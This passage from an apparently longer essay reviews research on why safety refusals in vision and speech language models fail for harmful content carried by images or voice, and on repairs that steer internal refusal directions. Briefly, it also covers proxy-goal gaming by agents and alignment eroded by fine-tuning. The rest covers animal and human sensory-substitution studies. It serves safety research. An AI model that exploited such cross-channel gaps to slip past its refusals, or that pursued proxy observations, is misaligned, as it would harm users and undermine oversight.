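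Testing an upgraded model only in text can also miss damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on a narrow set of harmful examples. The model then scored 41.2 for misaligned behaviour in text-only tests and 70.7 in tests with images.

### A boundary that still works

Zhang and colleagues looked inside the four open models for the cause. At one layer of each network, they took the average vector for harmful written requests that the model refused and subtracted the average vector for harmless written requests. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *d* that leads from answering towards refusing. An input *x* with the vector *e*(*x*) has the position

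$$s(x)=\big(e(x)-\mu\big)\cdot d,$$

where μ is the average vector for harmless inputs of the same kind. When *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ, the model usually refuses. To estimate τ, they pushed the vectors of 20 harmless inputs along *d* until the model refused, and took the median push.

The same direction also causes refusals when a request includes an image. Zhang and colleagues took 50 harmless requests with images for each model and pushed their vectors towards the boundary by τ. The models then refused 68–92% of them. An equally large push away from the boundary led to refusals of at most 8%, and a push at right angles to at most 18%, so disturbing the vectors doesn't by itself explain the refusals.

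Harmful requests are less likely to cross the refusal boundary when they include images. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful written requests crossed it, compared with 43% of those with images. The share fell from 89% to 52% in Llama 3.2 Vision and from 32% to almost zero in both LLaVA models. These shares roughly track the models' refusal rates, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism survives but requests with images often fail to trigger it.

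Text and images share a direction, but the push needed to cause a refusal differs between them, so Zhang and colleagues estimated τ separately for each. Because the pushes also made the models refuse harmless requests, the results show only that a model can still refuse when it sees a picture, and leave open whether it can tell which pictures call for a refusal.

### Moving the inputs back

If the boundary works, engineers can try to move the inputs. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each open model on 200 of the matched pairs. Let δ = *s*(*x*) − τ be how far a harmful input with an image lies past the boundary. Their training minimises the average of

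$$\lambda_1\log(1+e^{-\delta})+\lambda_2\max(0,\delta)^2,$$

where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are weights. The first term is large for an input that falls short of the boundary, and the second discourages moving an input far beyond it, which can make the model's answers incoherent. In alternate steps, the training keeps the vectors of harmless inputs close to where they were.

The repaired models refused, on average, more than 99% of the 772 requests held back for testing. Their scores on two general tests of image understanding fell by only 1.1% and 1.6%. The repair also worked on a separate collection of harmful requests with images. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper's figures for the unrepaired models vary. LLaVA-NeXT's refusal rate before the repair is 29% in the test of the repair but 4% elsewhere in the paper.

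Zhang and colleagues also tried training only the connector. This changes how pictures are translated for the language model but not the model itself. After training on the same 200 pairs, the system refused in 71% of cases, and its score on one of the general tests fell by about 10%. Better translation therefore recovered part of the old behaviour, but adjusting the language model worked better and did less harm to general performance.

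### Repairs that need less from the new sense

D'Incà and colleagues used no harmful images. They found a refusal direction from text alone, as Zhang and colleagues did, and strengthened it while the model processed an image. At first, this made the model refuse too often. In Gemma 3, the vectors for both safe and unsafe images already pointed somewhat towards refusal, so strengthening the direction affected both.

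To correct this, D'Incà and colleagues showed each model some randomly coloured images, which contain nothing to object to, and subtracted their average vector from the vector for each real picture. When five models were asked to write captions, their refusal rates for unsafe images rose from 0–23% to 43–79%, while refusals of safe images stayed at or below about 10%. Without the subtraction, one model refused 99% of the safe images. The method also worked on video, where refusals rose from 29% to 88% in Qwen3-VL but only from 5% to 12% in InternVL 3.5. It sometimes reduced general performance, with Qwen3.5's score on a general test falling from 51% to 38%.

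Harmful requests with images look too harmless in one study, while harmless images look too harmful in the other, which may partly be because the studies measured from different starting points. Zhang and colleagues measured each input's position from the average harmless input with an image, whereas D'Incà and colleagues at first measured from zero. The two results are compatible if a picture shifts the model's vectors for reasons unrelated to harm, by an amount that depends on the model and the layer.

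Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied requests with harmless wording that are risky only because of the accompanying image. In a pilot test, a model answered safely 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the text, but only 53.3% of the time when it was in the picture. They also read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL. In 37% of them, the model seemed not to have noticed the relevant part of the picture. For instance, a user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, the picture suggests that the friend can't use both hands, and the model drafts the invitation anyway. In the other 63%, the model responded to what was in the picture but raised no concern about it.

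Their repair starts from the difference between the model's vectors for harmful written requests, which it refuses, and for risky requests conveyed through images, which it doesn't. They refine this difference so that adding it changes little when a request is harmless. On a test where the text and the image are each harmless alone, Qwen3-VL's unsafe answers fell from 47% to 20%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the model wasn't simply refusing more.

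Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained a separate model to check content for other systems. They left one of four channels (text, images, video and audio) out of its safety training and then tested it on that channel. Its average accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 84.1% when the training included the channel. The loss was small, but the network they started from could already process all four channels, so the test gives little evidence about a sense that is new to both the network and its safety training.

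All four studies found that safety training in one channel can help in another. They disagree about what goes wrong without a repair, probably largely because their test cases differ. Zhang and colleagues use pairs in which the text version expresses the same harm, and they exclude harms that only an image can convey. Moving a vector across a boundary makes sense there, because the model has usually understood the request. It is less clear that this would help with the 37% of Xiao and colleagues' failures where the model seems to have missed the danger.

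### Hearing the words but missing the voice

Refusals carry over better to speech, at least when the harm is in the words. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found that a model's tendency to refuse spoken requests depends mostly on the language model it was built on, and very little on the audio-input features they tested. In one model, a refusal direction learned from written requests had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one learned from speech. The recordings were word-for-word readings of text, so the model may have treated them much like transcripts.

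Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of speech models on 22 tasks in *VoxSafeBench*. The models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, and Gemini 3 Pro refused somewhat more of the spoken ones. But models are not consistently safer with speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to speech than to text, while Qwen2 tended to do the reverse. In *VoxSafeBench*, Gemini 3 Pro revealed account numbers and similar secrets in 24% of written cases but about 80% of spoken ones.

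The models did much worse when only the voice revealed the risk. For example, a model asked how to drill holes in a wall should give an adult instructions but tell a child to find an adult. Gemini 3 Flash did best at this, taking the child's voice into account 49.3% of the time, while GPT-4o-Audio never did. When Wang and colleagues wrote "The speaker is a child" next to the request, the best of three text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. The comparison is loose because the text models weren't all the same as the speech models. Still, the leading speech models could usually identify such cues when asked directly, and all of them had been reminded that voices and background sounds might matter.

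This resembles what happened when the larder robot got its smell sensor. With hearing, a model can tell whether an adult or a child is making a request that would look the same in text. The larder robot's designers had never said whether sour milk counts, but strong text models can already answer a child appropriately when the text mentions one. The speech models only have to connect the sound of a child's voice with a response they can already give, so nobody has to extend the goal to cover a new distinction.

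### Moral judgements about described and pictured scenes

Refusal rates show how a model behaves but not how it ranks outcomes. To measure the ranking, researchers need to have the model choose between outcomes, ideally the same ones in both channels. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a large set of moral dilemmas in three forms: a short text, a picture with the description printed in it, and the model's own written account of that picture.

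In some dilemmas, the models had to decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others. When the dilemmas were presented as text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time if that meant sacrificing ten people to save one, and about 60% of the time if it meant sacrificing one to save ten. With pictures, it acted 30–35% of the time regardless of how many people were at stake on each side. LLaVA 1.6 went from rarely acting with text to almost always acting with pictures. The models could read the printed descriptions accurately, and most of them still responded sensibly to the numbers when working from their own written accounts of the pictures. Turning the picture into words therefore restored much of the old behaviour, just as an undo map lets a robot reuse an old policy.

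With text, the models strongly favoured saving people over animals, the young over the old and civilians over criminals, but most of these preferences shrank towards zero when the models were given pictures. Developers might not mind losing some of these preferences, since the models had also favoured women over men. People's characteristics could still influence decisions, however. In a separate test on the trolley problem, they accounted for 95% of the measured influences on one small model's decisions with pictures, up from 58% with written accounts. The number of lives at stake accounted for less than 5%.

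These six models, all now old, don't have a stable ranking across channels, though the problem may be shrinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent than most of the others, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller.

A difference between channels can be justified. *MM-SCALE* (2026) collects human judgements of written actions paired with images, and notes that the same action can become more or less acceptable depending on what the image shows. A fair test of stability therefore needs images that add nothing morally relevant to the text. Yang and colleagues tried to ensure this by building the text and images from the same specification.

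### What were the refusals about?

A refusal is a trained disposition that assigns no numbers to outcomes, so the methods for translating utilities don't apply to it directly. But developers wanted refusals to depend on whether an answer would do harm, and a written request is only evidence of that. The failures with pictures are therefore failures of reference, in which the refusal depends on the text instead of the harm, just as a robot's rule about milk might turn out to depend on the weight on the shelf.

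A model trained only on text examples could learn to refuse harmful requests or to refuse requests whose words sound harmful, since both rules would fit the examples almost equally well. Xiao and colleagues found some evidence that models learned something closer to the second rule. They compared pairs of requests that had the same unsafe image and the same intent, with one worded harmfully and the other innocently. Inside two models, the vectors for the paired requests were close together on an axis for meaning but far apart on the axis for refusal. Harmful words also received 16% of the models' attention to text, while harmful parts of an image received 3% of their attention to the image. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an image gives a model many more pieces to attend to than a sentence does.

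On this reading, the refusals responded to the same thing after the models gained sight, but sight created cases in which harm and harmful wording occur without each other, which had been rare in text. More written tests before the upgrade might not have revealed the problem, just as it took moving the coin to reveal the goal of the agents that ran to the end of the level.

The repairs make refusals follow harm more closely, but they rely on developers being able to say which inputs are harmful. Zhang and colleagues could use written requests to do this because each of their pictured requests had a written equivalent. A new sense can also reveal risks that nobody has described in words. Developers would first have to notice those risks themselves and decide how the model should respond.

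## How do animals and people bring old aims to new senses?

Animals and people already have aims when they gain a new sense, and nobody can rewrite those aims the way engineers retrain a model. Researchers have given new senses to ferrets, monkeys, rats and people. These subjects mostly learned to use the new sense to get something they already wanted, such as water or juice. The experiments seldom tested whether the subjects came to want anything else, and most of the evidence on that comes from people's own accounts.

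### Ferrets that see with the hearing pathway

Ferrets have very immature brains at birth, so surgeons can still change where their nerves grow. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerves from the eyes grew into the hearing pathway on one side of the brain. *Ferrets Provide Information on Plasticity of the Developing Brain* (Bioprocess Online, 2000) describes a test in which a ferret could get a reward on one side after a light and on the other side after a sound.

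Hurley and Noë explain in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* that the ferrets learned this rule with lights that reached only the normal side of the brain. When the researchers then showed them lights that only the rewired side of the brain could register, the ferrets went to the side for lights. If those lights had seemed like sounds, the ferrets would presumably have gone to the other side. The rule carried over to the new pathway, although the ferrets had had that pathway since birth.

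Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that the ferrets used the rewired auditory cortex to detect these lights, because they largely stopped responding to them when researchers destroyed it. But they argue that detecting a light is so basic that the auditory cortex needed no new abilities to do it. The ferrets could do somewhat more than detect light, since they could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal sight. The new sense also had a drawback, as later experiments found poorer hearing function in the rewired cortex, according to Georgia State University.

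When part of the brain starts receiving signals from a new source, people don't always feel those signals as coming from that source. Hurley and Noë describe amputees who feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing arm, apparently because signals from the face have spread into the part of the brain that used to serve the arm.

### A new colour for juice

Male squirrel monkeys normally have only two of the three light-sensitive pigments that people use to see colour. Katherine Mancuso and colleagues at the University of Washington trained two adult males, Dalton and Sam, to find a patch of coloured dots among grey ones on a touch screen, with a sip of grape juice as the reward. The monkeys could find blue and yellow patches but kept failing with hues in the red–green range.

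The researchers then used a virus to carry the human gene for the missing pigment into the monkeys' eyes. According to National Geographic's *Gene therapy gives full colour vision to colour-blind monkeys*, 15–30% of the green-sensitive cells also began to make the new pigment. One of the researchers says in Medical Xpress' *Color blindness cured in monkeys* (2009) that nothing changed for about 20 weeks, and then the monkeys began to respond to colours they had always missed. They could still do so two years later. The task and the reward were the same as before, so the monkeys only had to apply an old skill to more colours.

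Peli (2020), in *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision*, objects that the monkeys had to tell colours from grey but never red from green. A cell that responds to more wavelengths could make a patch stand out without giving the monkey a new colour. National Geographic reports that the monkeys could also tell blue-green from red-violet. That result is harder to explain this way, but it still isn't the test Peli wants. An extra pigment doesn't guarantee an extra dimension of colour. According to *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, some women have four types of colour-sensitive cell, and most of them see no more colours than other people.

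### Infrared light for water

Rats can't see infrared light. In 2013, Eric Thomson, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues at Duke University fitted rats with an infrared sensor connected to electrodes in the part of the brain that handles touch. The rats learned to find water at a port marked by infrared light, but took an average of 22 days to reach 85% accuracy.

In *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017) used four sensors spaced around the head. Most of the rats first learned the task with visible light. A rat pressed a button, a light came on at one of four ports, and the rat got water if it went there. The researchers then implanted the electrodes and gradually replaced the visible light with infrared. On some early trials the infrared came on about half a second before the visible light, so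 the rat could learn to associate the two.

| Where the infrared signals went | Had learned the task with visible light | Rats | Average days to 85% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual area | yes | 6 | 1.3 |
| Touch area | yes | 15 | 3.8 |
| Visual area | no | 3 | 4.0 |
| Touch area | no | 3 | 4.3 |

Practice with visible light seems to have saved time mainly when the new signals went to the part of the brain that already handled light. The untrained groups were small, and their rats also had no trials that paired the two lights. They still learned within about four days, so a rat doesn't need paired trials if it keeps getting water for choosing the right port.

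The rats could also combine the new sense with an old one. In a harder task with four ports, one had a visible light, one had an infrared light, one had both and one had neither. Only the port with both gave water. Some rats initially went to whichever infrared light they noticed first. After the researchers made the sensors less sensitive and enlarged the chamber, a second group reached 85% correct in fewer than four sessions on average. Rats with electrodes in the touch area could still judge the width of a gap with their whiskers, and some got better at it.

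All these animals, like the artificial agents that kept receiving true rewards after their observations changed, only had to learn how the new readings related to success. An animal that wanted only juice or water could have scored the same as one that had also come to like red or infrared light for its own sake.

### Seeing through the skin and feeling north

In 1969, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with 400 small vibrating pins in its back. A camera controlled the pins, so a blind person sitting in the chair could feel a coarse picture on their back. With practice, people learned to recognise objects such as a telephone or a cup. Those who moved the camera themselves came to perceive the objects as in front of them rather than on their backs, as the sensorimotor account of perception predicts.

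It is disputed whether such devices let people see, and Peli doubts that the usual tests can show that they do. In a trial of a device that displays images on the tongue, most blind users failed to recognise six out of ten words, even after repeated practice with those words. Peli and colleagues then trained sighted people on the same ten words, blurred until little but their outlines remained. When the ten words were mixed with 50 new ones, the sighted participants correctly named 82% of the practised words but only 24% of the new ones. They had mostly learned ten outlines, which was enough to pass the original test.

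A compass belt gives people new sensory information. Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues (2005) built one from vibrating motors, with the motor facing north always on. Four people wore it for six weeks. The belt improved their performance on navigation tasks, and two said their experience of space had changed. One strength of the study is that the wearers used the belt in daily life, where nobody rewarded them for using it. But they presumably already wanted to find their way around.

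### Things known by touch and then seen

In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if they became able to see. If they would, a goal such as "fetch the cube" could carry over to the new sense immediately.

Richard Held and colleagues (2011) tested five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, within two days of surgery that gave them sight. The patients felt or saw a shape made of large toy blocks and then tried to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they used touch for both steps and 92% when they used sight for both. When they felt the first shape and then looked at the pair, they were right only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some improved greatly within days or weeks, without special training.

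Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, agrees with earlier critics that the patients probably couldn't see sharply enough for a fair test. Someone can match two blurred pictures without seeing either as a shape that a hand could feel. Clarke adds that making the shapes easier to see might not help, because a patient could then work out the answer by reasoning instead of recognising the shape.

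Newly hatched chicks avoid some of these problems, because a day in darkness doesn't harm their sight. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in the dark beside wooden cubes, which were smooth for some chicks and studded with bolts for others. At least 24 hours later, each chick saw light for the first time, in an arena with one cube of each kind behind a mesh.

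Of 103 chicks, 72 approached a cube within six minutes. Of the time they spent near either cube, those that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61% near the smooth one, compared with 45% for those that had lived with bumpy cubes. The two groups already differed in the first minute. Most of the effect came from the chicks that had lived with smooth cubes, since the other group's preference for bumpy cubes was small enough to be due to chance.

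Unlike the rats, these chicks got no reward for choosing correctly and had never seen and touched a cube at the same time. Yet an attachment they had formed by touch influenced where they went by sight. This is the clearest case here of a new sense serving an old aim without further learning, although it involved only one simple property of a cube. This finding doesn't contradict the result from India, because the chicks had healthy eyes and the patients had missed years of normal vision.

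### How an inborn aim finds its object

The chicks were attached to the cubes because of filial imprinting, a form of learning in which young animals become attached, without reward, to whatever they are near. In nature, that is usually their mother. Chicks that have never seen a hen must somehow become attached to one rather than to a bush.

Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues worked out much of the answer in the 1980s by studying chicks. Chicks raised in the dark tend to approach a stuffed hen rather than a box, so they have an inborn preference. This crude preference depends mainly on the arrangement of the head and neck, and a stuffed duck or even a polecat attracts them about as strongly as a hen. Damage to one region of the forebrain stops chicks from learning to prefer a particular object but leaves the inborn preference intact. The inborn preference therefore seems to keep a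 chick close to something with a head and neck, while the chick learns through a separate process what that thing looks like in detail. The chick ends up following one particular hen, even though its inborn preference could not have specified her appearance.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a similar account of human motivation. In his account, most of the brain, including the cortex, learns a world model from scratch. A much smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that respond to things like pain and sugar. These fixed circuits can't interpret the world model, because its concepts differ from person to person. Byrnes suggests that predictors connect the two by learning to predict, from activity in the world model, what the fixed circuits will do next. Once a child has eaten cake, the thought of cake predicts sugar,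 and plans that involve cake become attractive.

A simple learning rule, which psychologists have used since the 1970s to describe conditioning, shows what this implies for a new sense. Let *z<sub>i</sub>* be 1 when pattern *i* in the world model is active and 0 otherwise, and let *s* be the signal from the fixed circuits. The prediction is the sum of the active patterns' weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, and each weight changes in proportion to the error:

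$$\hat s=\sum_i w_i z_i,\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i+\eta\,(s-\hat s)\,z_i.$$

A pattern from a new sense starts with a weight of 0, so at first it doesn't change what the animal wants. If infrared light alone precedes water worth 1 and the learning rate η is 0.2, the prediction rises to about 0.89 after ten trials. But if an older cue already predicts the water perfectly, the prediction error is 0 and a new cue that arrives with it gains no weight. Leon Kamin found this effect in the 1960s, when rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned little about a light later added to the noise. Robots that ignore a new touch sensor because their cameras are good enough may have a similar problem.

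How quickly an animal connects a new signal to an inborn aversion, such as its dislike of shocks, also depends on the signal's route through the brain. MIT News' *Adult brain shows more plasticity than previously believed* reports that mice normally learn to fear a sound after it precedes a shock once, but need many more repetitions to fear a light. In *Acceleration of visually cued conditioned fear through the auditory pathway*, Newton, Ellsworth and colleagues found that mice learned to fear a light faster if their eyes were connected to the hearing pathway. That pathway runs directly to the amygdala, which is essential for learning fear and which Byrnes counts among the learned predictors.

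On Byrnes's account, inborn aims can survive large changes in the world model because the fixed circuits keep correcting the predictors. The drawback is that these aims resemble observation goals. Saccharin satisfies a circuit that responds to sweetness, much as putting a brick on a scale satisfies a robot's goal of making the scale read "full".

Makin and Krakauer argue that genes lay out what each part of the cortex can do and that no part is ever free to take on just any function. This view challenges Byrnes's account somewhat, but he could accept much of it, since a system can have inborn wiring and still have to learn all its concepts. The findings on chicks challenge his account more directly. If a chick learns everything about sight from scratch, it is hard to see how a preference learned by touch could guide its first look at a cube. Versace and colleagues suggest that brain areas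 linking the senses already work at hatching. Byrnes could reply that the link belongs to the fixed circuits, but then those circuits contain more than crude detectors.

The account also works better for seeking sugar and avoiding pain than for social aims such as being admired or helping a friend, which no simple detector seems able to recognise. Byrnes treated the origin of these social aims as an unsolved problem and later proposed possible mechanisms.

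### New likes and dislikes

Some animals and people disliked the new signals themselves. Thomson and colleagues watched for rats that scratched their faces or stopped working, which they took as signs that the electrical current was unpleasant. Peli cites a study of 16 people with retinal implants who found the result fundamentally unlike natural sight. Their experience didn't improve with time, and users eventually gave up the devices. They had presumably wanted to see, and they judged the implants by that aim.

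The compass belt may have given one wearer a new want. After the 2005 study ended, he told *Wired* magazine that he felt lost without the belt, and he bought a satellite navigation device that he checked constantly. He might have come to value knowing where north was for its own sake, or only learned how much it helped him find his way.

Bach-y-Rita reported that blind people who used his device to look at a loved one's face could make out some features but, disappointingly, felt nothing. With only 400 points, the picture may have been too coarse to convey an expression, and the users had no memories attached to it. Byrnes's account suggests a further explanation. The eyes connect directly to fixed circuits in the brainstem, while a camera that acts on the skin bypasses them, so it might provide the information in a face without triggering the inborn responses to it.

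People who gain sight through surgery have reported new likes. In 1728 the surgeon William Cheselden described a boy of about 13 who could see after his cataracts were treated. The boy had expected the people he loved most to look the most beautiful and his favorite foods to look the most pleasant, and was surprised that they didn't. He most enjoyed looking at smooth, regular objects, though he couldn't say what shape they were. His new likes didn't follow from his old ones, but nothing in Cheselden's account suggests that he loved anyone less.

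Sidney Bradford lost his sight as a baby and regained it in 1958, aged 52, after corneal grafts. Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace, who studied him, reported that he loved bright colours but found the world drab and was upset by flaking paint and other blemishes. He had been confident and active as a blind man, but after the operation he became depressed and often spent his evenings sitting in the dark. He died less than two years after regaining his sight. He could now see things he disliked that he had never noticed by touch, but he had also gone from being an impressively capable blind man to a sighted man who saw badly, which could have depressed him even if his aims had stayed the same.
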